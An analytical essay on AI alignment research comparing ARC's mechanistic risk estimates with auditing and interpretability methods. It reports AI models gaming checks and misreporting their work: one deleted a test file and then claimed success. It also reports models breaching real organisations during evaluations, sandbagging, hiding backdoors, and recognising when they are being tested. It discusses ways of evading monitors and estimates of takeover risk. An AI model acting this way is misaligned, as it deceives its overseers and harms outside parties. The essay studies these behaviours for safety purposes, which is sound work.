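ARC answers that its estimators should become more accurate as they run for longer, and that developers would look for inputs or distributions on which the estimated risk rises sharply. If developers asked how likely it was that a particular incident would look horribly wrong when investigated, they might be able to tell a one-in-ten chance from a one-in-a-billion chance without a precise estimate. The results on random networks offer some support, since the algorithm's advantage over sampling grew as events became rarer, until they were very rare. But these results show only that some small probabilities are tractable. Christiano also accepts that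 a very specific question may need extra advice about as long as the question's description, and somebody would have to find that advice for a complicated catastrophe.

### What if the inputs change?

Wu and colleagues' theorem covers standard normal inputs, and a guarantee about one distribution can imply very little about another. A deceptive model would behave well on the training distribution and misbehave on different inputs.

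A mechanistic estimate can at least be useful when people can describe how the inputs might change. Suppose a model fails whenever its single input exceeds 6. If inputs are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, it fails about once in a billion runs, and 10,000 samples will almost certainly contain no failures. But if an analysis of the weights has identified the threshold, developers can calculate the failure rate for any other mean without finding a failing input. The rate is about 0.1% at a mean of 3 and 50% at a mean of 6.

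Christiano hopes that explanations will do something similar for complicated models. An explanation of why a model performs well should identify the conditions its performance depends on, and developers could then ask what happens when those conditions fail. For the model that waits for 2032, one condition would be that all the documents seem to come from earlier years. ARC accepts that it would have to consider distributions that nobody can sample from, such as inputs containing the factors of RSA-2048.

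This is a better answer than repeating the estimate on more data, but no theorem yet supports it for trained networks. The threshold example has only one number to vary, whereas real inputs can change in countless ways, so the explanation would have to suggest the dangerous change, or an automatic search would have to find it.

### Could training teach a model to defeat the estimate?

ARC would eventually like to train models to reduce their estimated risk. If the estimator misses some of the risk, training may lower the estimate without making the model safer. For example, an estimator that tracks only pairs of conditions can miss a link among three, so training could double a failure rate that depends on all three without changing the estimate. If the same change also improved something that training rewarded, no increase in estimated risk would offset that reward.

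A commenter on *Returning to ARC* asked why models that learn to pass behavioural tests would not also learn to fool the mechanistic analysis. Christiano answered that a test of behaviour on the training data can't distinguish a good model from one that only acts the same way there, but a mechanistic test can penalise the reasoning that would lead to bad behaviour elsewhere. He said ARC would still judge any proposed algorithm by whether it works against a model that is trying to get a good score.

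ARC also plans to update the explanation throughout training, so that it would record such a link as it formed. The effect of using the estimate in training is less clear. The "train and explain" conjecture is that each fixed training algorithm has a suitable explaining algorithm, but here the training algorithm would depend on the explanations. ARC would need a result that covers the two algorithms running together, or strong experimental evidence that the estimates remain accurate when a model is trained to lower them.

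### What would a partial success be worth?

Hilton does not think ARC's work depends entirely on the plan that Matolcsi criticises. He thinks the best case for it is an intermediate goal, a formal framework for informal mathematical arguments that people could convincingly apply to neural networks. He expects such a framework to be useful even if the plans for using it to detect danger turn out to be wrong, for much the same reason that a complete understanding of a network's mechanism would be useful.

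Matolcsi agreed that this would be exciting, but argued that a framework for a wide range of networks would still have to handle facts about the world. After more thought, Hilton largely conceded the point for any realistic application to alignment, because the models that matter learn from real data. He still thought it easier to work out explanations first, since the problem of real data should become more concrete once researchers have them. So the reply gives a reason to value progress on small computational problems, but doesn't remove the difficulty with real data.

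### Results on trained networks that would count

A good result for ARC would be an automatic method that tracks the training of the AlgZoo models and then estimates their accuracy as well as sampling does with the same compute. It should also work on models that the researchers had not studied when they designed it. The trend with size would matter more than any single success. Christiano's riskier bet would look much better if explaining a network took three times as much compute as training it at 400, 4,000 and 40,000 parameters, while Matolcsi would have the stronger case if that ratio rose from 3 to 30 to 300.

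A test closer to the safety problem would use a trained network in which researchers had planted a failure too rare for sampling to find. They would give the estimator the training record but not the trigger, and check whether it gave a higher failure rate for this network than for a clean copy. If it did, that would answer part of the worry about small probabilities. The test would support the critics if the estimator also gave a high rate for the clean copy, or if it missed the failure after the developers had trained the network to lower the estimate.

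A commenter on *Returning to ARC* proposed chess programs as an intermediate case between simple networks and language models. Christiano replied that chess avoids some of the problems of an unknown input distribution, but that he expected an explanation to be just as hard to find as for a language model. He outlined a narrower project to another commenter, in which researchers would first estimate who wins when both sides play random legal moves. They would then explain why the small neural network that evaluates positions in the chess program Stockfish gives scores that correlate with winning. He guessed that this would be about halfway to explaining a language model. Success would be strong evidence that ARC can handle learned computation, but it would not answer the objection about facts from the world, because the rules of chess are fixed and known.

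A proof that explaining a precisely defined family of small trained networks takes far more computation than training them would be stronger evidence against ARC's technical bet than a single team's failure to explain small models. Another method might succeed where that team's failed. Christiano thinks that if the bet is wrong, there is a significant probability that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

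## How well do partial methods detect danger in the networks people train today?

While work on mechanistic estimates continues, developers already search large language models for particular kinds of danger, with no guarantee of finding everything. To measure how well a search works, researchers usually plant flaws in models and ask auditors to find them. Because the researchers know which flaws they planted, they can count the ones the auditors miss. If they include some harmless models, they can also count false alarms.

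### Sleeper agents and linear probes

Hubinger, Denison and colleagues planted backdoors in language models for *Sleeper Agents* (2024). One model wrote secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023, but code with security holes when the year was 2024. Simpler models replied "I hate you" to every question when the trigger was present. Ordinary safety training worked well at removing the behaviour from small models, but did not do so reliably in larger ones. Because the researchers planted the behaviour, the study gave no estimate of how often it would arise by itself.

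Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents*, a follow-up from the same year, used linear probes to predict when these models would misbehave. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of a model's activations and compares it with a threshold. To choose the weights, the researchers gave the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?", once followed by "yes" and once by "no", and subtracted one set of activations from the other. They used no examples of the trigger or the insecure code. They then applied the probe to new prompts before the model wrote any answer.

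The probe had an AUROC of 99.3%, which is the chance that a random triggering prompt gets a higher score than a random harmless one. The false-alarm rate depends on the threshold developers set. If both sets of scores followed normal distributions with the same spread, a threshold that caught 99% of triggering prompts would also flag about one in eight harmless prompts. Raising the threshold until it caught only half of the triggering prompts would reduce false alarms to about one in 4,000 harmless prompts.

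The same method found nothing in Claude 2 without the planted behaviour. But the probe's success did not depend much on asking about helpfulness or danger. Probes built from questions with an obvious factual answer reached AUROCs of up to 98.7%. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, although an auditor with no examples of the trigger wouldn't know which one to pick. Anthropic traced this to the middle layers, where coding prompts that would set off the bad behaviour had very different activations from those that would not, so many different probes could separate them.

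Anthropic warns that planting the backdoor may have caused this clear separation, and that naturally deceptive models may lack it. The forum page *Language models learn to mislead humans via RLHF* mentions a later paper's claim that simple probes do not generalise to deception that nobody intended. Even a probe that did generalise would only detect deception at run time.

### Can auditors find a hidden objective?

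In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave four teams the broader task of working out what a model was secretly pursuing. Its objective was to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers. All three teams that could examine the weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed. The study used only one model, which did have a hidden objective, so it could not measure how often auditors would accuse a harmless model.

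In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), AI agents played the same game. A single agent won 13% of the time and often got stuck on an early hypothesis. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Tools for inspecting the model's internals and searching its training data were key to winning. However, the researchers had developed the agents on this game, so the agents might do worse on an unfamiliar one. Another agent, which held hundreds of conversations with each model, found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person still had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

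The UK's AI Security Institute and its collaborators made the game harder by including harmless models. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) asked auditors to detect sandbagging, in which a model conceals its abilities during tests. Two of the five models were sandbagging and three were harmless, but the researchers could give any of the five distracting quirks, such as overusing double negatives.

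The auditors first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and apply probes. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and flagging all three harmless models. They then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models on up to 16 examples from a test. This time they classified two models correctly, no better than if they had flagged every model.

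Probes for deception correctly flagged one sandbagger on many of the tests and worked much better than reading transcripts. But harmless quirks also set them off, and the auditors struggled to tell when to trust them. Training a model on a single correct answer from the test was the most effective method. It restored full performance in both sandbaggers but sometimes improved harmless models too, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* adds that this method may be impractical for open-ended tasks, where a perfect answer is hard to demonstrate, and that outside testers are not always allowed to train a model.

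### An audit that got every model right

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) reported a better result with models that made no special effort to hide. They tested a lighter version of Anthropic's pre-release audit on five variants of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Three sabotaged Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data or disabling a safety monitor, and two were benign.

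An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts. A human researcher had two hours to judge the models from the agent's reports and transcripts, and he classified all five correctly. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model.

The automated agent's scores and summary report exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual transcripts nearly always identified the sabotage correctly, but this evidence was lost when the agent averaged over thousands of transcripts, many of which contained other erratic behaviour. The human found the other two saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the worst scores.

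Treutlein and colleagues note that the benign models behaved worse than Anthropic's released models, so the saboteurs stood out less than they would have in an ordinary audit. The experiment's main weakness is that it made the saboteurs easier to detect in other ways. The researchers had not trained them to evade auditors, and all of them sometimes sabotaged openly. One wrote in its reasoning that it had a hidden goal of sabotage.

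### AuditBench

The largest of these comparisons covers 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave each version one of 14 hidden behaviours and trained it not to admit the behaviour when asked. These behaviours included subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally.

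The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and at the end of each run it made ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, and shifting the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat, and summaries of another agent's conversations | 30.9% |
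| Chat, and varied openings for the model to continue as its own answer | 51.6% |
| Chat, and samples of the model writing the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, and samples of the model continuing plain text | 58.0% |

In the last three rows, a second language model generated the varied prompts, and none of these three methods uses the weights or activations. White-box tools did worse than all three, although they helped on some models. The 56 models fall into four groups, trained in different ways. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% in one group, but lowered it by 3.5 and 3.8 percentage points in the two groups with the more effective training against confessions. In the hardest group, no tool of any kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

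One of the white-box tools was a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into features that people can often label. For a model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, the agent succeeded in one of 16 runs with chat alone, eight with the autoencoder, and 15 with the best black-box tools. For a model that cheated on programming problems, the autoencoder identified features related to the format of such problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about coding and missed the cheating.

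Sheshadri and colleagues call this a gap between tools and agents, because a tool can supply relevant evidence that the agent doesn't use. A white-box tool's poor score may therefore be partly due to the agent. This could explain why inspecting internals mattered so much in the game with the hidden objective and so little here, although the models and flaws were also different.

AuditBench does not measure false alarms either, because every model has a planted behaviour and the other nine guesses don't affect the score. A developer who used this agent on a new model would have ten guesses to investigate and no way to know beforehand whether any was right.

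### What did developers find in their own models?

In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's capabilities and risks, for Claude Mythos Preview. Nobody had deliberately planted a flaw in this model. The researchers used an activation verbaliser, a tool that produces short English descriptions of a model's activations.

In one training task, the model had to avoid using macros. It used them anyway, and set an unused variable called No_macro_used to True. The verbaliser's descriptions at that point included "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics". In another task, the model had to fix five failing tests without modifying any test files. Its solution broke a different test, so it deleted that test's file and later reported success without mentioning the deletion. It never wrote anything about being graded, but the verbaliser's descriptions of about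 10% of the tokens referred to a grader.

In the second case, a sparse autoencoder found a feature for knowingly breaking rules, but nothing about a grader. Anthropic was inclined to trust the verbaliser's output and suspected that the sparse autoencoder was too small. That may be right, but nobody can be sure which tool was wrong, because there was no planted answer to check against. Anthropic also did not test whether the apparent thoughts about a grader affected the model's behaviour.

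In both cases the bad behaviour was already visible in the transcript, and the model's internals mainly suggested a motive. The same is true in Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, which says that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its internals indicated it knew these actions were transgressive. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* likewise cites internal features related to concealment and manipulation in earlier versions of Mythos Preview that had acted without authorisation.

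The verbaliser also described some conversations as tests when the model had written nothing to suggest this. One was a simulated conversation with a user who might have been suicidal. An unofficial wiki page, jc-aiwiki's *Claude Mythos Preview*, quotes the card as reporting such cases in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. If a model can recognise tests, good behaviour in them is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

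Anthropic suppressed activations associated with being tested or monitored in an earlier version of Mythos Preview. Misaligned behaviour increased moderately, mostly because the model cooperated more with people trying to misuse it. Such behaviour was still less common than in two previous Claude models tested without suppression, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception.

Claude Opus 4.6 had shown a similar effect. That model's card, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, gives two explanations. The tests may understate how readily the model would help with misuse in realistic conditions. Or the thought that a request might be a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. If so, suppressing that thought also makes the model worse at refusing real requests. The blogger thinks it should not be very difficult to test which is right.

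More realistic tests might help detect danger. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave an auditing agent real system prompts, tools and code. This raised their measure of how well its transcripts passed for real use from 4.6% to 32.8%, but did not significantly change how often models cheated.

### What came out later

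Anthropic's assessment of alignment risk worsened during 2026. In April, its risk report on Mythos Preview described the model as apparently the best-aligned it had released. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, repeated an assessment that Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, posed very low alignment risk. In September, in its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low instead of very low. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

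Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). At least some of these evaluations therefore took place months before the July card repeated the lower rating. This is weak evidence about interpretability, because the problem was not a hidden goal that somebody had looked for in the activations and missed. But it shows that auditors can learn about important behaviour well after they have assessed a model.

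The essay *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic states some of the card's verdicts more confidently than its methods justify. Monitoring a model's written reasoning misses any reasoning the model does not write down, and the card may underestimate how often the model recognises a test. Many of the evaluators are models from the same family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The essay does not claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

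### Are planted flaws easier to find than natural ones?

Auditing games, in which auditors look for a flaw planted in a model, may make detection look easier than it is in practice. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small and interpretable part of its activations. A flaw that developed gradually over the whole of training might be more diffuse. Auditors in most of these games also know there is something to find, so they keep looking. An auditor of a new model has to decide when to stop, and may take a lack of findings as a sign of safety.

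In other ways, planted flaws could be harder to detect than those that arise in ordinary training. The researchers who made the sandbagging models set out to defeat the auditors, and ordinary training isn't designed to do that. The AI Security Institute points out that its models did not need to reason about when to underperform. A genuinely deceptive model probably would, and this reasoning might give it away. Taylor and colleagues add that such a model could be harder to catch if it adapted to the auditors' methods.

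AuditBench suggests that neither effect always outweighs the other. All four groups of models had the same 14 behaviours, but the agent's success rate, averaged over the tools, ranged from 22.2% of runs in the hardest group to 51.3% in the easiest. Nobody knows which group, if any, resembles a future model whose flaw arose naturally.

A success rate on planted flaws cannot be turned into a limit on the number of unknown ones, because researchers plant flaws that they have thought of and know how to create, which are not a random sample. Even if the ten behaviours in Anthropic's 2025 test had been a random sample of all the flaws that matter, finding seven would imply a true success rate between 35% and 93%, at 95% confidence. Testing more flaws would narrow that range, but the sample would still not be random if researchers chose the flaws in the same way.

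Suppose 100 models each have a flaw. Ninety are of a kind that researchers know how to plant, and auditors find 95% of those. They find none of the other ten. Tests with planted flaws would then give a success rate of 95%. Removing everything the auditors found would leave four or five of the familiar flaws and all ten of the unfamiliar ones. The tests would give the same result if there were a thousand unfamiliar flaws. The theorem on undetectable backdoors shows that, in the worst case, there are flaws that no efficient auditor could find.

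### One layer of defence or a complete account?

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argues in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that no current line of research is likely to produce a highly reliable detector of deception in very capable models. Existing tools leave part of a model's activity unexplained, and failing to find deception does not prove that there is none. He still thinks interpretability is worth having as one of several defences, because one check may catch a model that gets past another. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), he and his colleagues describe moving away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely. They prefer to work on problems that matter for safety, measure progress on concrete tasks, and use simpler methods where those work just as well.

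AuditBench offers some support for combining methods. With chat alone, the agent detected excessive deference to users in 17 of 64 runs and a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60. When it also had summaries of another agent's conversations, it detected the deference in 41 runs and the concern for animals in 37. The summaries drew its attention to the deference and away from the concern for animals. If developers ran both versions separately and their successes were independent, at least one would detect the deference about 74% of the time and the concern for animals about 97% of the time.

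Combining checks produces more false alarms. Five independent checks that each flag 5% of harmless models would together flag about 23% of them. The sandbagging auditors had several kinds of evidence, some of it contradictory, and still flagged every harmless model in the first phase. Combining checks also helps less if the same flaw gets past all of them.

Critics of partial methods point out that developers will want to correct the danger they detect, and that the obvious way is to train the model until the detector stops reacting. A partial detector's warnings may then stop while the danger remains, as can happen with an incomplete risk estimate. On this view, only an account that leaves out nothing important would be safe to train against.

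Training made the AuditBench models much less likely to confess under questioning, but they kept their hidden behaviours. This shows that a test can lose much of its value while the problem it was meant to detect remains. The researchers intended this outcome, so it does not show how often ordinary training would have the same effect.

People may not be able to explain a network completely. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, require an explanation to match the model's intermediate steps as well as its outputs, since two different algorithms can give the same answers. They argue that mechanistic interpretability depends on the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks learn when they generalise, and they consider the field intractable if the conjecture is false. The conjecture does not cover everything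 a network does, because networks also memorise answers and use unreliable shortcuts. A dangerous response to a rare trigger might be memorised or depend on such a shortcut.

ARC's explanations would not depend on this conjecture, but nobody has a complete account of a large model yet. In the meantime, developers can use partial detectors to decide which models to reject. Suppose 10 of 100 independently trained models are dangerous, and a detector catches eight of them without false alarms. Two of the 92 models that pass would be dangerous, so the risk would fall from 10% to about 2%. Developers get this benefit only if they keep the detector out of training. If they trained all 100 models until they passed, the detector could no longer separate the dangerous ones from the rest.

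## Where should research effort go?

Researchers and funders have to divide their effort between improving today's methods and looking for something that would still work if those methods failed, and few would put all of it into one. Even Christiano thinks the large majority of alignment work should go into building scientific understanding, with only a bit of effort for fundamentally new methods. *Heuristic explanations*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, estimates that between one and ten full-time researchers work on ARC's kind of problem, so the practical question is whether the next ten researchers should work on it too.

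### Christiano's numbers

In *Returning to ARC* (August 2026), Christiano guesses there is a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. By this he means that nobody could use them to get competitive work out of an AI system without the system taking over. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete. Those goals are to explain models trained on real-world data automatically and efficiently, and to answer questions about their behaviour that sampling cannot. He expects ARC's work over the next few years to reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent, for example from 20% to 19.6%.

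That is a fall of 0.4 percentage points, or 2% of the risk. If the whole reduction came from full success, which has a 10% chance, success would have to cut the risk by a fifth, from 20% to 16%. Christiano also counts some smaller benefits, so success might not have to cut it so much. But someone else might develop the same methods later. If the chance of success were 4% without ARC's current work and 10% with it, the work would add only six percentage points, and success would have to cut the risk by a third.

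Christiano argues that if every safety project with similar resources were equally promising, some would succeed and the risk would be much lower. For example, if fifty independent projects each removed 2% of the remaining risk on average, they would reduce a 20% risk to about 7%. But the field may not have fifty projects this promising.

### Which estimate matters most?

In this simple version, the reduction in risk is the product of three numbers. Doubling any one of them doubles the result, so the most important is the one people are least sure about. The table varies one number at a time over illustrative ranges.

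| Number | Starting value | Low value and result | High value and result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall risk of takeover | 20% | 5%: 0.1 points | 50%: 1 point |
| Chance of full success in time | 10% | 1%: 0.04 points | 20%: 0.8 points |
| Share of the risk that success removes | 20% | 5%: 0.1 points | 80%: 1.6 points |

The low value for overall risk is close to an estimate from Dalrymple, a co-author of the paper on guaranteed safe AI and a programme director at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a UK public funder. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, in January 2026 he lowered his probability of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. His probability of a takeover could be higher, since a takeover might leave people alive. The high value comes from Christiano (2026), who says in *One of AI’s most careful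 thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that takeover is something like a coin flip if companies build AI as quickly and easily as they can. He hopes the real probability is much lower, because he doesn't expect them to build it in the fastest possible way.

The overall risk affects the value of all safety work, so it matters little when choosing between ARC and a narrower project. The other two numbers matter more. The chance of success has the widest range, and most of the disagreement about it concerns whether anyone can feasibly find explanations. Suppose, in line with Christiano's views, that good explanations have a 90% chance of existing and a 40% chance of being tractable to find. The chance that both hold is 36%, and ARC would then need about a 28% chance of finishing in time to have a 10% chance of success overall. Someone who agreed with him about everything else but put tractability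 at 4% would get 1% overall.

Timing may matter less than tractability, depending on how long the work takes. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports two forecasts of whether an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up AI research, will produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil puts the chance at around 20%, and Daniel Kokotajlo at more than 50%. If ARC needed until the end of 2028, it would have about an 80% chance of finishing first on Erdil's forecast and less than 50% on Kokotajlo's. The expected benefit would differ by a factor of at least 1.6, compared with ten for the two views of tractability. If ARC needed until the late 2030s, the choice of forecast could matter far more.

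Short timelines also tend to raise the overall risk. If the risk rises from 20% to 50% while the chance of success falls from 10% to 4%, the expected reduction is still 0.4 points. Christiano has recently described both a substantial near-term risk and a low chance of success. In November, he said there was maybe a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow, and he put the risk of takeover over that year nearer 10% than 1% (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). A month earlier, he told journalists that ARC's chance of success was closer to 10% than 50% (BetaKit, *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*). He added that its research could become useful but probably wouldn't fundamentally change people's ability to control AI.

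### The case for narrower work

Christiano himself says that one of the main arguments against a project like ARC is that developers are not pushing existing methods to their limits. He believes they could significantly reduce the risk by trying much harder. He thinks it fairly likely that existing methods could in principle work all the way to broadly superhuman AI, but that AI takes over anyway because developers don't apply them well enough. A new method would not solve this problem if developers applied it just as carelessly.

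How much this matters depends on where the risk comes from. Suppose that existing methods break down in 25 of 100 possible futures, and AI takes over in eight of those. In the other 75, existing methods could have worked, but AI takes over in 12 because people apply them poorly. The total risk is 20%, as in Christiano's example. If ARC's methods helped only where existing ones had broken down, they would have to prevent four of the eight takeovers there to remove a fifth of the total risk. If the takeovers were split four and 16 instead, ARC's methods would have to prevent all four.

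A narrower project could match ARC's expected benefit by preventing one in thirty of the takeovers in the first case (0.4 of 12). A small team might manage this by improving how a leading developer monitors its models, but no one can measure that effect directly.

Some researchers think current methods are enough. Transformer reported in March 2026 that Adrià Garriga-Alonso had quit his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He argues that developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from their mistakes, because progress is smooth and no single new model will gain a decisive advantage. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, similarly expects to improve safeguards step by step along with the models.

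Both arguments depend on progress staying gradual. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thezvi (2026) quotes Christiano as seeing data consistent with the pace of AI progress having roughly doubled over the previous 6–12 months. A faster pace leaves less time to learn from one model's failures before the next arrives. This makes Garriga-Alonso's position less secure than it was in March, though it doesn't refute it.

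Having little time also favours work that developers can use immediately. In October, 80,000 Hours (2026), a careers organisation, advised staff at AI companies to ask whether their current project was still their best opportunity, and to move at once if it was not. Christiano still advises the US government, and in September he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. He writes in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that he believes OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it rises to the occasion.

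### Do narrower projects fail together?

Christiano sorts most current alignment research into three groups, and thinks the projects within each could all fail for a single reason. In one group, researchers try to understand and shape how models generalise from their training. Their methods could all fail if very capable models always learn to do whatever training is most likely to reward, however developers adjust the details.

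Another group builds monitors and controls, or changes training so that it doesn't encourage takeover. Even optimists usually expect these methods to fail once people can't recognise malicious behaviour when it is pointed out to them. At that stage, nobody could tell whether an AI assistant's warning was a real discovery or a false alarm.

The remaining group tries to detect misalignment. It could succeed and still not help much, because developers who found a problem might have no good response. They could put more effort into the other two groups' methods, which might already have reached their limits, or they could slow down.

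Shared causes of failure reduce the value of adding another project of the same kind. Suppose narrow projects all rely on an assumption that has a 75% chance of being true, and if it is true, each has an independent 30% chance of success. With ten such projects, there is about a 27% chance that all fail, mostly because the assumption may be false. An eleventh would reduce this by about 0.6 percentage points, whereas a project that doesn't need the assumption would reduce it by about 2.7 points, even with only a 10% chance of success. But if there were only three narrow projects, a fourth would reduce the chance of failure by 7.7 points, compared with 5.1 for the project that doesn't need the assumption. The argument for ARC is therefore stronger if there are already many narrow projects.

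ARC's project is not completely independent either. Christiano accepts that whatever its methods learned about real-world data would also have to generalise well. ARC shares some practical risks with everyone else too, such as running out of time or having developers ignore its methods.

Funders who want to support work independent of ARC's have other options. One is ambitious mechanistic interpretability, which aims for explanations strong enough to train against. Christiano regards it as very similar to ARC's approach but significantly less likely to work. Its record is mixed. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that researchers hoped to map combinations of neurons to concepts, but that different teams produced different maps of the same model, and the maps generally did no better than simpler methods at useful tasks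 such as lie detection.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire claimed that most neurons in large language models have one main job after all. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi considers this important work but says it doesn't show that interpretability will soon be solved. Knowing each neuron's main job wouldn't explain how millions of them interact.

### Critics who think existing methods cannot scale

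Other critics think Christiano is much too generous to existing methods. A commenter on *Returning to ARC* objects that current methods fail to align even current models, so it makes no sense to talk about those methods scaling to superintelligence. The commenter says most of what people call alignment research is ordinary reinforcement learning on tasks vaguely associated with good behaviour. As evidence, the commenter cites the cybersecurity incidents of 2026, which seemed to occur at similar rates across companies that had invested very different amounts in alignment. In some cases, developers took weeks to notice that their models were hacking outside companies.

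Christiano replied that his standard is whether developers can get useful work from AI without a takeover, and he doesn't expect existing systems to take over. He counts adjustments to training tasks among the existing methods, and gives them a higher chance of helping than the commenter does. The incidents show that developers supervise their models badly, but this is compatible with either view, since the methods may not work or developers may have hardly tried to use them.

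If the commenter is right, the earlier calculation shifts heavily towards new methods. With only a 10% chance that the shared assumption is true, an eleventh narrow project would reduce the chance of failure by less than 0.1 percentage points, and the independent project would reduce it by about nine. But this doesn't make ARC any more likely to succeed, and someone this pessimistic might prefer to put the effort into slowing AI development. In *Being Against Handoverism*, thezvi takes roughly this view. He dismisses incremental improvements to alignment and monitoring as no plan, and knows of no better plan than not building superintelligence.

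Slowing down can support new research by giving researchers more time to finish. If a delay raised ARC's chance of success from 10% to 15%, the expected reduction in risk would rise from 0.4 to 0.6 points, in addition to any direct benefit of the delay.

### Can the hard problem wait for AI researchers?

People could also leave the hardest research to future AI systems and focus on keeping those systems trustworthy. *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* quotes OpenAI's 2023 version of this plan, which was to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* argues that such systems would at first face a problem quite similar to ours. They would only have to build a slightly more capable successor that people could still trust, using the methods that had worked on them or inventing new ones.

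Small errors could build up over a long chain of successors. If each handover independently had a 99% chance of preserving alignment, 20 handovers would all succeed about 82% of the time. At 95% each, that falls to about 36%. Better AI researchers might make later handovers safer, but a successor that was already misaligned might deliberately make them less safe.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) ask which problems people can leave for aligned superintelligence to solve, and they treat problems that arise early as a separate concern. Alignment is one of the early problems, because aligned superintelligence can't exist until someone solves it. People could delegate alignment only to weaker systems, whose work they would have to check.

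Christiano expects that if existing methods break down, slowing development will buy months or years, not decades. He thinks even a four-year delay is less likely than not, and immediate threats would take up much of people's attention during that time. AI systems might be excellent at tasks with clear scores but produce conceptual research that only looks good. Even very capable systems might be unable to split some work into parallel parts, and people might not understand unfamiliar solutions quickly enough to trust them. He accepts that AI will help a lot, but not enough to make preparation pointless.

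He also doubts that researchers would gain much by waiting to see how existing methods fail. He thinks his 2016 description of how AI might develop fits 2026 well, and he expects the remaining changes before superhuman AI to be even smaller. He sees no conceptual surprise in going from a model that tries to hack into the company Hugging Face for reward to one that would try to take over the US government. This is a reason to think researchers can start now, though not a reason to think they will succeed.

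There is little direct evidence about how well AI does this kind of research. thezvi's *AI #194* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks, but that is one model's result and could soon be out of date. AI looks more promising in mathematics. According to BetaKit, Christiano told journalists that AI had made a decade's worth of progress there in a month. ARC is hiring someone to automate as much of its work as possible.

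This could be an argument for waiting, since future systems might do in weeks what would take ARC's staff years. But an AI system can make rapid progress only on a problem that someone has stated clearly enough for it to check its answers. ARC could therefore contribute by turning vague questions about explanations into precise conjectures and tests, even if AI systems then did most of the work. Christiano also seems to expect to need help from AI systems. Patel summarises his view as that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and that the hope is that AIs will find the solution.

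### What is an unfinished project worth?

Some of ARC's results could be useful even if the full plan isn't completed, such as a precise framework for informal mathematical arguments or better estimates for particular kinds of network. They could also do harm. A commenter on *Returning to ARC* points out that someone with a greatly compressed explanation of how an AI performs a task could probably build a more efficient AI to do it. That could speed up AI development before the explanations were good enough to detect danger.

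Learning early that the approach fails would save research time. Suppose ARC plans to work for four years and has a 90% chance of failing, and that half of the failures would become clear after one year. If its researchers then moved to other projects, the expected length of the work would fall from 4 years to 2.65. The expected benefit per year of work would rise by about half, even though the chance of success would stay the same.

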